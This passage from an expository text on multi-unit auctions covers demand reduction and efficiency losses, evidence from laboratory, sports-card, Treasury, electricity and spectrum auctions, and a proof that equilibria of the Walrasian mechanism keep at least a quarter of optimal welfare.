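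Even these theorems assume *private values*, meaning that each trader knows what a unit is worth to them and that the others' information would not change this value. Ausubel and colleagues show how trade can collapse without this assumption, using a model based on George Akerlof's work on used cars. A car is worth $s$ to its seller, who knows $s$, and $1.5s$ to a buyer, who knows only that $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Trade is always worthwhile. But at any price $p$ up to 1, only sellers with $s$ below $p$ accept, so the average car on offer is worth $0.75p$ to the buyer, who refuses. Without a subsidy, no voluntary mechanism can produce any trade. Efficient trade would require cars to be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

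More traders can make a double auction more efficient when the units are identical and each trader has only part of the information about their value. Reny and Perry (2006) studied such an auction with bids restricted to a fine grid of prices. They showed that, apart from exceptional cases, a large enough market has an equilibrium that is almost efficient and whose price reflects nearly all of the traders' information. Unlike Cripps and Swinkels's theorem, this result guarantees only that at least one such equilibrium exists, so other equilibria could be much less efficient.

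## Evidence from laboratories and from bond, power and spectrum auctions

Researchers cannot tell from a bid alone how much value a misreport wastes, because the bidder's true value is private. In laboratory experiments, they set the values themselves, telling each buyer what a unit is worth and paying the buyer that amount minus the price. They can then calculate the share of possible gains that the traders achieved, which economists call the market's *efficiency*.

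### Laboratory tâtonnement

Joyce (1984), in *The Walrasian Tâtonnement Mechanism and Information*, tested Walras's process with traders who each had a single unit to buy or sell. Prices converged well and efficiency averaged more than 97 percent, even though traders held back some demand and supply. How much buyers held back compared with sellers depended on whether traders could see how many people on the other side wanted to trade.

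In theory, traders can waste little value in this process if each buys or sells only one unit. All the Nash equilibria then lead to the competitive outcome, according to a version of a later study reprinted in 2000. A buyer who wants one unit can hold back only by leaving the market for that round.

That later study, *An Experimental Examination of the Walrasian Tatonnement Mechanism* (Bronfman, McCabe and colleagues, 1996), gave each trader several units and changed the values, costs and clearing price every period. Some versions showed traders the flow of orders. Some also had an *improvement rule*, which locked certain traders out of the next round if they had placed no order in the current one. This rule can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy when each trader has one unit, but not when traders have several, because they can hold some back without ever dropping out.

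The benchmark was the *continuous double auction*, in which traders post offers and accept one another's at any time, so units sell at different prices. Bronfman and colleagues found that every version of tâtonnement was less efficient, and only the one with full information and no improvement rule came close. Prices were still competitive. Bronfman, McCabe and colleagues (2008) explain in a later summary, *The Walrasian Auction*, that if one side of the market held back to gain an advantage, the other side held back to neutralize it.

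The design of another experiment, in *The impact of brokers on the dynamics of a Walrasian auction* (2012), shows how a market can have the right price and still lose some of the gains from trade. Five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to five units. If they all reported truthfully, they would trade 25 units at a price between 51 and 52, for a total gain of 75. If they all reported four units instead, supply and demand would still match at the same price, but only 20 units would trade and the total gain would be 60.

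In this experiment, the auctioneer changed the price by a fixed multiple of the gap between demand and supply and stopped after twelve rounds. Only 7 of the 24 auctions without brokers cleared. As the last round approached, the price tended to jump between far too high, where sellers offered as much as they could, and far too low, where buyers ordered as much as they could. Auctions that failed to clear produced no gains, so these failures lost more of the possible gains than any misreporting did in the auctions that cleared. In other groups, two of the ten traders acted as brokers, who saw three other traders' orders before placing their own. About 60 percent of those auctions cleared, partly because brokers often placed orders that helped to balance the market.

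Bronfman and colleagues' auctions had no such limit and ended only when the market cleared, so their losses came from the units that traders held back. In a continuous double auction, a trader can hold back a unit for most of the period and still sell it at the end. Sellers with market power did this in earlier experiments, which is one reason their withholding caused only small losses. In tâtonnement, a trader can't sell the unit later, because all trade takes place the first time the reports match.

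Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) let supply and demand change at random in double auctions and found higher efficiency when the possible gains from trade were large. Markets that clear at one price can approach the competitive equilibrium even when traders have several units. This happened over time in Plott and Pogorelskiy's *Call Market Experiments* (2016), where traders could see one another's orders before each of two auctions a day.

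### One person against computers

Experiments with a fixed supply make it easier to separate demand reduction from other mistakes. In *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1999), one person competes for two units against three or five computers. The person values both units equally, at between $0 and $7.50 each. Each computer wants one unit and bids its true value. The price is the highest losing bid.

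A person bidding against computers does best by bidding their value for the first unit and zero for the second, as in Ausubel and colleagues' example of two bidders with values from 0 to 100. A higher second bid might win another unit or only raise the price of the first. Adding computers makes both outcomes less likely in the same proportion, so the best strategy does not depend on the number of computers.

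Kagel and Levin calculated what this strategy does to the auction on average.

| | Three computers | Five computers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the person bids truthfully | $7.49 | $9.27 |
| Revenue if the person bids zero for the second unit | $6.01 | $8.57 |
| The person's profit from bidding truthfully | $0.74 | $0.35 |
| The person's profit from bidding zero for the second unit | $1.11 | $0.53 |
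| Welfare lost through the zero bid | 3.1% | 1.4% |

With three computers, demand reduction cuts the seller's revenue by a fifth but welfare by only about 3 percent. Most of the lost revenue goes to the winners, who pay less for their units.

The subjects were students at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In the basic sealed-bid version, 44 people each played 25 auctions for money, and the results below are from the last twelve. About 61 percent of bids for the second unit were more than five cents below value, compared with about 12 percent of bids for the first. As predicted, the share of low bids for the second unit was almost the same with three computer bidders as with five. But only about a fifth of the second bids were zero, so most people reduced their demand by less than would have been best for them.

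Many people bid above value on the first unit, which theory does not predict. They did so in 27 percent of first bids with three computers and 43 percent with five, although the instructions warned that this could only lose money. Fifteen of the 44 people consistently bid above value. They lost about 12 cents per auction on average, when the best strategy would have earned them 74 cents. Of the others, eight bid almost optimally, six hardly reduced their demand, and fifteen reduced it partly.

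Overbidding is hard to unlearn because bidders often lose nothing by it. A person who values an item at $5 but bids $6 loses money only by winning at a price above $5. More than half of the first bids above value led to no loss, so people could easily think the strategy was working.

Overbidding lowered efficiency by giving units to people who valued them less than a computer bidder did, while incomplete demand reduction raised it by letting people win second units that they valued more. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and efficiency was 97.3 percent, compared with 97.5 percent in equilibrium. Without the fifteen overbidders it was 98.7 percent. Efficiency close to the prediction is therefore weak evidence that people are playing the equilibrium.

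### Why a rising price helped

People came much closer to the best strategy when the price rose on a screen and they could see each computer bidder drop out. In this format, only 11 percent of second bids affected the price, compared with about 31 percent of sealed second bids, and overbidding almost disappeared.

An example with values up to 100 suggests why. A person who values each unit at 90 sees the second-to-last computer drop out at 50. Giving up one unit immediately ends the auction and earns the person a certain 40. If the person stays in for both units and the last computer drops out before 90, the price will be about 70 on average, for a total profit of about 40. If the last computer stays in past 90, the person earns nothing. A bidder can see that this gamble is unattractive without calculating the best sealed bid in advance.

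The rising price alone did not help. When Kagel and Levin hid from 18 other people when the computer bidders dropped out, the bids again resembled those in the sealed-bid auction. When they instead announced the second-highest computer value before a sealed-bid auction, many people ignored it. More people used the number when it appeared in yellow next to the space for bids and they had to write it down. But when their own value was higher than this number, they still bid above the number for the second unit half the time, compared with 26 percent of the time with the clock.

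Results differ slightly in auctions of a single item. Zhang discusses a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price clock carry it out. This display removed about half of the difference in truthful bidding between a sealed-bid auction and a clock auction with visible exits. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40 percent of the difference. Watching the price rise may help more when bidders only have to learn to bid their value than when they have to learn to bid less than their value.

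Practice also helped. Twelve people who had already bid in the sealed-bid auction returned for a longer session. By its end, eight were earning within 5 percent of the maximum, up from one at the end of the first session. These were not typical subjects, because Kagel and Levin had tried not to invite the worst overbidders back.

Another 27 people played Ausubel's ascending auction, where a bidder wins units one by one and has no reason to understate demand. About 21 percent of second bids were more than five cents below value, a third of the share in the sealed-bid auction. Twenty-three of the 27 earned within 5 percent of the maximum. Kagel and Levin think this format may do well partly because it rewards truthful bidding, which people are inclined to do anyway.

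| Auctions with five computers | Uniform price, sealed bids | Uniform price, rising clock | Ausubel's auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency | 98.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Actual efficiency | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Predicted revenue | $8.65 | $8.93 | $9.18 |
| Actual revenue | $9.44 | $9.13 | $9.21 |

Each session used different random values, so the predictions for the two uniform-price auctions differ. Ausubel's auction wasted the least, but the sealed-bid auction raised the most money, contrary to theory. Much of the additional revenue came from people who overbid, and without them it falls to $9.10.

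Using computer bidders that always bid truthfully keeps the experiment simple, but it means the human bidders don't have to predict what other people will do. Kagel and Levin warn that results could differ if all the bidders were human.

### Sports cards in Orlando

List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, tested the theory on people buying something they wanted. At a sports-card show in Orlando in June 1998, they ran 164 sealed-bid auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half of the auctions charged a uniform price and half charged VCG payments. Some cards had a book value of $3 and others of $70, and the 328 cards were worth almost $10,000 in total. Nobody took part in more than one auction, and professional dealers and other visitors bid in separate auctions.

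Because List and Lucking-Reiley did not know what the cards were worth to each bidder, they compared average bids under the two payment rules. Bids for the second card were lower under uniform pricing, as theory predicts. Bids for the first card should have been the same under both rules, since bidders do best by bidding their true value for it under either one, but they were significantly higher under uniform pricing.

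The two bidders ended up with one card each significantly more often under uniform pricing. This shows that demand reduction changed who got the cards, but it doesn't show how much value was wasted, because a split was inefficient only if one bidder valued a second card more than the other valued a first. Revenue did not differ significantly between the two rules, perhaps because higher first bids offset lower second ones.

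With only two bidders, a losing second bid is very likely to set the price. *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders* (Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans, 2004), a follow-up with baseball cards, found that demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect as the number of bidders rose. Kagel and Levin found no such change, but theory did not predict one for their experiment, where each participant valued two units equally and faced rivals who wanted only one unit each.

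### Inferring values from Treasury bids

Researchers who study bond auctions cannot assign values or switch the payment rule at will. Instead, they usually assume that bidders choose the most profitable bids and work backwards. In the linear model of uniform-price auctions, a bidder who buys $q$ units at price $p$, with a price impact of $\mu$, must value the last unit at

$$p + \mu q.$$

The auction records contain $p$ and $q$. Researchers estimate $\mu$ from the rivals' bids. One method is to repeatedly draw sets of bids from the data and calculate how the price would respond to a change in one bidder's schedule.

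The earlier example with five bidders and 30 units shows how much the conclusions depend on this step. The price was 2, the largest bidder bought 9 units and the smallest bought 3. The true price impact was 1/3. Someone who saw only the bids would reach the following conclusions under different assumptions about the price impact.

| Assumed price impact | Value of the largest bidder's last unit | Value of the smallest bidder's last unit | Estimated welfare loss |
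|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (price-taking) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/3 (correct) | 5 | 3 | 1.06 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |

A researcher who assumes that bidders take the price as given will treat their bids as their values and conclude that the auction is perfectly efficient. Assuming twice the true price impact makes the estimated loss six times the true loss. Bidders' mistakes also distort the estimates, so applying the formula to Kagel and Levin's overbidders would give the wrong values.

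The best-known estimate of how much bidders understate their values in the United States comes from a 2018 article by Ali Hortaçsu, Jakub Kastl and Anthony Lee Zhang on Treasury bill and note auctions between July 2009 and October 2013. The main bidders are *primary dealers*, the banks and brokers that trade directly with the Federal Reserve. Some other investors bid through these dealers, who therefore learn something about demand before the auction. The dealers offered lower prices than other bidders did. According to the estimates, they valued the securities more than the others did but understated their values by more.

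Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang estimate the bidders' total surplus at about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average and the efficiency loss at about 2. The surplus stays with the bidders, so it is not part of the lost welfare. Both estimates are small relative to the sums involved, but they depend on the assumption that bidders respond optimally to one another.

### Generators in California and Texas

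In electricity auctions, researchers can estimate costs without relying on bids. A power plant's cost of producing another unit depends mostly on the price of fuel and the plant's efficiency, which are often known. Generators are sellers, so they misreport by asking for more than their costs or by offering less than they could profitably produce. List and Lucking-Reiley cite Catherine Wolfram's 1998 study of England and Wales, which found that generators bid above their costs in the way theory predicts.

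In 2002, Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak published a study of California's wholesale electricity market from June 1998 to October 2000. They calculated what prices would have been if every generator had acted as a price-taker and compared them with actual prices. In the first two years, prices were nearly competitive in months of low demand but well above competitive levels in the summers.

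Spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak attributed 59 percent of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to market power, 21 percent to higher production costs, and 20 percent to profits that lower-cost plants would have earned even in a competitive market.

Most of this $4.1 billion was a transfer from buyers to generators. Most households and businesses paid regulated prices, so they had little reason to use less electricity when the wholesale price rose. Welfare fell mainly when a firm held back a cheap plant and a more expensive one ran instead. Suppose a firm withholds a plant that could produce one unit for $40, another plant produces it for $55, and the price of all 1,000 units sold rises by $15. Buyers pay $15,000 more, but welfare falls by only $15, the extra cost of producing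 that one unit.

Cost estimates also have weaknesses. A plant shut for repairs can look as if its owner is withholding it, and the fuel bill leaves out the cost of starting a plant and the value of saving a reservoir's water for later. But a researcher who measures costs separately from bids can check whether firms bid optimally instead of assuming it.

In a 2008 article, Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller calculated the most profitable bids for each firm in the Texas electricity spot market, given its costs, its advance sales and its rivals' bids. Firms there had usually sold part of their output in advance, which changes their incentives. A firm that has already sold 500 units and produces 600 gains from a higher spot price on only 100 of them. If it produces only 400, it has to buy the other 100 and gains from a lower price.

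The largest firms came close to these bids. Many smaller firms asked far too high a price to increase their output, and so passed up profitable sales. Neither the cost of adjusting plants, nor limits on transmission lines, nor collusion could explain this. Hortaçsu and Puller suggest that small firms had too little at stake to justify the expense of bidding well. These firms improved over time, but in the meantime their cheap plants sometimes stood idle while more expensive ones ran.

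The Texas market therefore lost welfare in two ways. Large firms used their influence on the price, as equilibrium theory predicts. Small firms had little influence on the price but still bid further from their costs than was profitable. A bound on welfare in equilibrium covers only the first kind of loss, because small firms that could profit by changing their bids are not in equilibrium.

Bidding rules can also keep participants from reporting what they want. Hübner and Hug explain that a participant in Europe's day-ahead auction can submit a group of up to 24 alternative production or consumption plans, of which the auctioneer accepts at most one. A battery owner might have many more profitable combinations of hours for charging and discharging. If the best one is missing from the group, value may be lost even though every bid is truthful. But many participants in Germany and Luxembourg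 did not use all 24 plans in 2023.

### Two phone companies and ten blocks of spectrum

Germany's 1999 spectrum auction is the clearest case of large bidders dividing the goods almost at once. The government offered ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum in an ascending auction, where each new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last. According to a 2002 article by the economist Paul Klemperer, Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million for blocks 6 to 10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, had bid even less.

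Adding 10 percent to 18.18 million gives 20 million. T-Mobil bid this amount for blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the other five. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the blocks at the same price. A T-Mobil manager later said that there had been no agreement but that the company had understood Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

If either company had tried to win more blocks, its rival would probably have responded by raising the price of the blocks that company already held. Stopping early was therefore profitable even without an agreement, for much the same reason that two bidders in a uniform-price auction may each settle for one unit. The ascending format, unlike a sealed-bid auction, also let Mannesmann propose the division publicly and see whether T-Mobil accepted it.

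The government probably received much less than it would have if the companies had competed for every block. The equal split may have been close to efficient if each additional block was worth less to a company than the one before, but two rounds of bids are too little evidence of the companies' values to tell.

In laboratory experiments for *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*, Goeree, Offerman and Sloof studied auctions where existing companies could either split the licences at a low price or bid high to keep a newcomer out. Demand reduction was common in the ascending format, even when the newcomer's entry hurt the existing companies.

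In some spectrum auctions, bidders have a reason to exaggerate their demand rather than reduce it. If licences for neighbouring regions are worth more together, a company may bid more for one licence than it is worth alone, in the hope of winning the others too. Kagel and Levin give an American example of each case. In the sale of nationwide narrowband licences, additional licences do not seem to have been worth more to a bidder than earlier ones, so bidders had a reason to reduce their demand. In a sale of regional broadband licences, some licences seem to have been worth more in combination.

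## The 2014 bound: equilibrium keeps a quarter of the best welfare

Experiments and bidding records show how much value particular markets lose, but they can't rule out much larger losses elsewhere. In 2014, Babaioff and colleagues published a limit on these losses for markets of any size. If buyers have gross-substitutes valuations and don't overbid, every Nash equilibrium of the Walrasian mechanism achieves at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. Theorems about large markets had given no such guarantee for a market with three or four dealers.

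### Separate auctions for each item

The proof builds on work on the *simultaneous item auction*, a simpler way to sell many items. Each buyer submits one bid per item, and the highest bidder on each item wins it. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) studies a first-price version, in which winners pay their own bids, and a second-price version, in which they pay the second-highest bid.

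These rules spare buyers from reporting a value for every bundle, but they make bidding risky. Someone who needs only one of two flats may win both if they bid on both, or neither if they bid on one. Roughgarden and colleagues trace the first measure of the resulting welfare loss to a 1979 paper by Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Robert Weber. In a version with two buyers and two items, each buyer values either item at 1 and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, both pick an item at random. Half the time they pick the same one and the other goes unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 instead of 2. When there are as many items as buyers, the share of the best possible welfare achieved falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, as their number grows.

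In 2008, George Christodoulou, Annamária Kovács and Michael Schapira proved that second-price item auctions achieve at least half of the best expected welfare in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, provided buyers do not overbid. Their proof does not require calculating the equilibria, which are usually too complicated to work out. In 2009, Tim Roughgarden described a pattern common to many proofs of this kind and called it *smoothness*. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) adapted it to auctions in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*.

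The pattern is easiest to see in a first-price auction of one item. Suppose a buyer with value $v_i$ considers bidding half of it, and let $p$ be the highest bid in the current equilibrium. If the new bid wins, the buyer keeps $v_i/2$. If it loses, the buyer gets nothing, but $p$ must be at least $v_i/2$. Either way, the buyer's utility is at least $v_i/2 - p$. In equilibrium, the buyer with the highest value already gets at least this much, and no other buyer loses money. Welfare is the buyers' total utility plus the seller's revenue, $p$, so it is at least half of the highest value.

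In general, a mechanism is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if buyers have alternative reports $b_i^*$ such that, whatever everyone is currently reporting,

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\,R(b).$$

Here $u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i})$ is what buyer $i$ would get by switching to $b_i^*$ while the others keep their bids, OPT is the best possible welfare, and $R(b)$ is current revenue. Equilibrium welfare is then at least $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ times OPT. Bidding half of one's value gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 1$. A well-chosen random bid raises $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/e$, and later work that assumed independent values raised the guarantee for a single item to 74.3 percent, according to *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply* (2026).

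Syrgkanis and Tardos also proved that the guarantee still holds when different sellers run smooth auctions at the same time, as long as winning in one auction doesn't make winning in another more valuable. Truthfulness, however, can fail in this setting. Bidding one's value is always best in a single second-price auction, but a buyer who needs one flat and faces two such auctions has no bid that is always best in either.

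The inequality above uses revenue to measure how much competition a buyer faces. But in the Walrasian mechanism, a rival's high bid on an item can keep others away even if the rival pays nothing for it. Syrgkanis and Tardos handle such cases with a weaker kind of smoothness, which counts both what buyers pay and what they say they would pay for the items they win. This gives a useful guarantee only if buyers cannot exaggerate their values too much.

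### Why overbidding must have a limit

Suppose one item is for sale at the lowest clearing price. One buyer values it at 1 and bids 0. The other values it at a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and bids 10. The second buyer wins for free, and the first would have to pay 10 to win, so neither can gain by changing their bid. Welfare is $\varepsilon$ instead of the best possible 1, and the ratio $1/\varepsilon$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

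In this *bullying equilibrium*, the second buyer takes a serious risk. If the first buyer bid 1, the second would have to pay 1 for something worth almost nothing. Babaioff and colleagues therefore limit how much risk buyers take. A report has *exposure factor* $\gamma$ if, whatever the others report, the buyer never pays more than

$$(1+\gamma)\,v_i(S_i)$$

for the bundle $S_i$ that the report wins. With $\gamma = 0$, the buyer can never lose money. A bid of 10 for an item worth 0.1 has an exposure factor of 99. In a market with one item, a buyer with exposure factor $\gamma$ can shut out a rival whose value is up to $1+\gamma$ times as high.

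The proof needs the limit to apply to bids as well as payments, so that the buyer's reported value for the winning bundle, $b_i(S_i)$, is at most $(1+\gamma)v_i(S_i)$. Babaioff and colleagues derive this from the limit on payments by assuming that some set of rival reports would make the buyer pay the full reported value of that bundle. The assumption is true when reports are additive, but clearing prices can make it false for other reports.

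For example, suppose a buyer reports 8 for item s, 9 for item t and 12 for both, as buyer C did earlier. If the buyer wins both, s can cost at most 3 and t at most 4, for a total of at most 7, because at higher prices the reported demand would no longer include both. Someone who needs only one item, and so values the pair at 9, could report 12 for it without risking a loss. For the Walrasian mechanism, the theorem is safer to state with a limit on the bids themselves, as the paper's abstract does for the main result by assuming that buyers "do not overbid".

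### Reporting half the true valuation

Let $b_i$ be buyer $i$'s equilibrium report and $S_i$ the bundle it wins. Let $O_i$ be the buyer's bundle in the best possible division. For any set of items $T$, let $W_{-i}(T)$ be the highest total reported value the other buyers could get from $T$.

Suppose buyer $i$ alone switches to reporting $\tfrac12 v_i$ and wins some bundle $S'$. The mechanism never charges more than the reported value, so the buyer's utility is at least $\tfrac12 v_i(S')$. The mechanism also maximizes reported welfare, so giving the buyer $S'$ must look at least as good as giving them $O_i$:

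$$\tfrac12 v_i(S') + W_{-i}(M \setminus S') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 v_i(O_i) + W_{-i}(M \setminus O_i).$$

The others can't do better with part of the stock than with all of it, so $W_{-i}(M \setminus S')$ is at most $W_{-i}(M)$. The buyer's utility after switching is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12 v_i(O_i) - c_i, \qquad\text{where}\qquad c_i = W_{-i}(M) - W_{-i}(M \setminus O_i).$$

The charge $c_i$ is the value the other buyers claim they would lose if they could not have $O_i$.

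Under gross substitutes, the charges sum to at most the total reported welfare, $\sum_i b_i(S_i)$. Let $W(T)$ be the highest reported welfare from $T$ when all the buyers take part. Adding a buyer never reduces the welfare lost when $O_i$ is removed, so $c_i \le W(M) - W(M \setminus O_i)$.

If we remove the bundles $O_1, O_2, \dots$ one after another until no items are left, the losses in $W$ add up to $W(M)$. Under gross substitutes, $W$ has diminishing returns, so removing $O_i$ from the full stock lowers $W$ by no more than removing it later, when fewer items remain. The charges therefore add up to at most $W(M)$, which equals $\sum_i b_i(S_i)$ because the mechanism maximizes reported welfare.

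This step would fail with complements. Suppose the wearer from the shoe market wins the pair with a reported value of 3, but the best division gives one shoe each to two other buyers. Taking away either shoe lowers the wearer's reported value by 3, so the charges add up to 6, although the reported welfare from the pair is only 3.

In equilibrium, no buyer gains by switching, and a buyer's utility is at most the value of their bundle, since payments are never negative. Putting the steps together,

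$$\sum_i v_i(S_i) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT} - \sum_i b_i(S_i) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT} - (1+\gamma)\sum_i v_i(S_i),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{OPT} \;\le\; (4 + 2\gamma)\sum_i v_i(S_i).$$

Without overbidding, equilibrium welfare is therefore at least a quarter of the best possible. The guarantee falls to a sixth if $\gamma = 1$ and to a tenth if $\gamma = 3$.

Half is the best fraction for this argument when $\gamma = 0$. If buyers consider reporting a fraction $\alpha$ of their values instead, the same steps give a bound of

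$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} + \frac{1+\gamma}{\alpha},$$

which equals 4 at $\alpha = 1/2$ and is larger at any other fraction. When buyers overbid, a higher fraction helps slightly. For $\gamma = 3$, reporting two thirds gives a bound of 9 instead of 10.

The proof uses only one property of clearing prices, that buyers never pay more than they bid. It therefore applies to any mechanism that maximizes reported welfare and meets this condition, including the VCG mechanism and one in which winners pay their bids. It also holds whether the Walrasian mechanism picks the lowest or the highest clearing prices.

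### Private values and learning

The guarantee extends easily to buyers who don't know one another's values, because each buyer can calculate half of their own valuation without knowing anything about the others.

In 1999, Sushil Bikhchandani showed that equilibria of first-price item auctions are fully efficient if buyers know one another's values and don't bid at random. When each buyer wants only one item, the proof relies on the fact that a buyer could always bid just above the current price of the item they would get in the best division. But when rivals bid at random, a buyer doesn't know in advance what price they have to beat, so the proof fails. The example with two buyers and two items shows that equilibria can then be inefficient.

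In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each buyer's plan earns at least as much on average as always reporting half their true valuation. The inequalities in the proof hold for every combination of values, so they also hold on average. Expected welfare is therefore at least $1/(4+2\gamma)$ of the expected best welfare.

The buyers' values may be correlated, as when every dealer values a bond more highly after good economic news. Correlation makes item auctions harder to analyse because each buyer must choose which items to bid on, and the best choice depends on the others' values. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira had each buyer draw values for imaginary rivals from the known distributions, then bid on the items the buyer would get in the welfare-maximising allocation with those rivals. This works only if values are independent. Roughgarden and colleagues report that, with correlated values, some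 auctions that satisfy the ordinary smoothness condition can lose almost all the possible welfare as the number of buyers and items grows.

The welfare guarantee can hold even if buyers never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the same buyers meet every day and adjust their reports as they learn. A buyer has *no regret* if, in the long run, their average utility is at least as high as any single fixed report would have earned against the others' actual reports. Simple learning algorithms achieve this. If every buyer has no regret, applying the proof's inequality to each day's reports and averaging over many days gives the same guarantee for average welfare.

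For this mechanism, the proof compares each buyer's actual utility with only one alternative, reporting half the true valuation. If no buyer overbids and each does at least as well as under that alternative, together they achieve a quarter of the best welfare, even if some much better report exists.

Small mistakes also lower the guarantee only slightly, from 25 percent to 23.7 percent if each buyer earns at least 90 percent of what they would have earned by reporting half their values. The fifteen persistent overbidders in Kagel and Levin's experiment fell short of that condition, because they lost money and reporting half their values can never lead to a loss.

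### An efficient equilibrium and a wasteful one

Every market with gross-substitutes buyers also has an efficient equilibrium without overbidding, if buyers know one another's values. Under the true valuations, there are prices that clear the market, with each buyer getting a bundle of items. In this equilibrium, each buyer bids exactly those prices on the items in their bundle and nothing on any others.

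For buyers C and D, these prices are 6 for item s, which goes to C, and 7 for item t, which goes to D. C bids 6 for s only and D bids 7 for t only. They bid on different items, so the lowest clearing prices are zero. To win t as well, C would have to pay 7 for something that adds only 4 to C's value. D would have to pay 6 to add s, which is worth exactly 6 more to D, so D would gain nothing. The outcome is efficient, and the seller gets no money.

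The *price of stability* is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. Here it is 1, so some equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the worst equilibrium, because to reach the best one, buyers need to know the right prices and the right division before they bid.

If the buyers coordinate on the wrong division instead, they can lose almost half the welfare. Suppose buyers H and J each need one stall at a street market.

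| | Value of the left stall | Value of the right stall | Bid on the left stall | Bid on the right stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer H | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer J | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

H gets the right stall and J gets the left one, both for free, so each has a utility of 1. To get the left stall, H would have to outbid J and pay 1, leaving H a utility of 0.9. J is in the same position. These bids are therefore an equilibrium with a welfare of 2, although swapping the stalls would raise it to 3.8. As the higher value approaches 2, the ratio of the best welfare to the equilibrium welfare approaches 2.

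In the same example, more welfare is lost if buyers may overbid. Let $\gamma = 2$, and suppose each buyer's less valuable stall is worth 0.5 instead of 1. H and J can now bid 1.5 on these stalls, three times their value. Each has a utility of 0.5 and would get only 0.4 by switching. Welfare is 1, while the best possible is still 3.8. In general, the ratio of the best welfare to equilibrium welfare can come arbitrarily close to $2 + \gamma$.

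This example raises the lower bound on the price of anarchy to 2, from the 4/3 that demand reduction alone produces. The upper bound is 4, so the paper leaves open whether equilibria without overbidding can lose more than half of the best welfare, though they can't lose more than three quarters. The paper's slides list this gap as an open problem.

The equilibrium with the stalls is also less plausible than demand reduction. Each buyer needs only one stall, so under the lowest clearing prices truthful reporting is a best choice for each of them, whatever the other does. H gains nothing by hiding an interest in the left stall, and would benefit from revealing it if J ever bid less than 0.9 for it. By contrast, a buyer who wants several items can do strictly better by reducing demand. The evidence for losses of nearly half therefore comes from buyers who settle on a bad division when they could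 report truthfully at no risk.

Adding buyers does not by itself remove the problem. With a hundred copies each of H, J and both stalls, a buyer like H who wants a left stall still has to outbid a buyer like J and pay 1. But one spare left stall would upset the equilibrium, because a buyer like H could then take it for free. Cole and Tao therefore study large auctions in which the number of copies of each good is uncertain.

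### Other valuations and payment rules

Babaioff and colleagues extended the result to *XOS* valuations, also known as fractionally subadditive. A buyer with such a valuation has several lists of item values and applies whichever list gives the bundle the highest total:

$$v(S) = \max_{\ell} \sum_{j \in S} w_j^{\ell}.$$

A buyer who needs only one item has one list for each item, with that item's value and zeros for all the others. All gross-substitutes valuations are XOS, but some XOS valuations are not gross substitutes. Suppose a shopkeeper could use either rooms a and b, worth 2 each, or room c, worth 3. Adding b to c alone gains the shopkeeper nothing, but adding b to a and c raises the total value from 3 to 4. Room b adds more value when the shopkeeper already has more rooms, which gross substitutes rules out.

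With XOS reports, the charges in the proof may add up to twice the reported welfare. Without buyer $i$, the others' total reported value from the full stock is at most the reported welfare of all the buyers together. If the others then lose $O_i$, they can still keep the rest of their current bundles. The charge is therefore at most $b_i(S_i)$ plus the reported value of the items in $O_i$ that the others hold. Summed over all buyers, each part is at most the total reported welfare. Using twice the reported welfare in the final step changes the bound from $4 + 2\gamma$ to $6 + 4\gamma$.

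The slides also give bounds for two other payment rules.

| Payment rule | Gross-substitutes buyers | XOS buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Walrasian prices, or any others that never exceed bids | $4 + 2\gamma$ | $6 + 4\gamma$ |
| VCG payments | $2 + \gamma$ | $3 + 2\gamma$ |
| Winners pay their bids | 2 | 3 |

VCG's bound is smaller because its proof can use a deviation in which each buyer reports their full valuation instead of half of it. A VCG payment is the loss a buyer causes the others, so a truthful buyer's utility is at least $v_i(O_i) - c_i$. Summing over buyers gives a bound of $2 + \gamma$ for gross-substitutes buyers. In the Walrasian mechanism, a buyer who reports the full valuation may have to pay all of it, so the proof can't guarantee them any utility.

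When buyers need only one item, VCG payments equal the lowest clearing prices, so the example with H and J shows that $2 + \gamma$ is essentially the best possible bound for VCG. Truthful reporting is always a best choice under VCG, but other, inefficient equilibria can still exist.

When winners pay their bids, revenue equals reported welfare. Welfare is the sum of utilities and revenue, so adding revenue to the utilities cancels the charges in the proof, and equilibrium keeps at least half of the best welfare. With XOS buyers, the charges may be twice the revenue. If these buyers consider reporting two thirds of their values, the charges count for half as much, the revenue again cancels them, and at least a third of the best welfare remains. Neither bound depends on $\gamma$, because a winner who bids above their value loses money.

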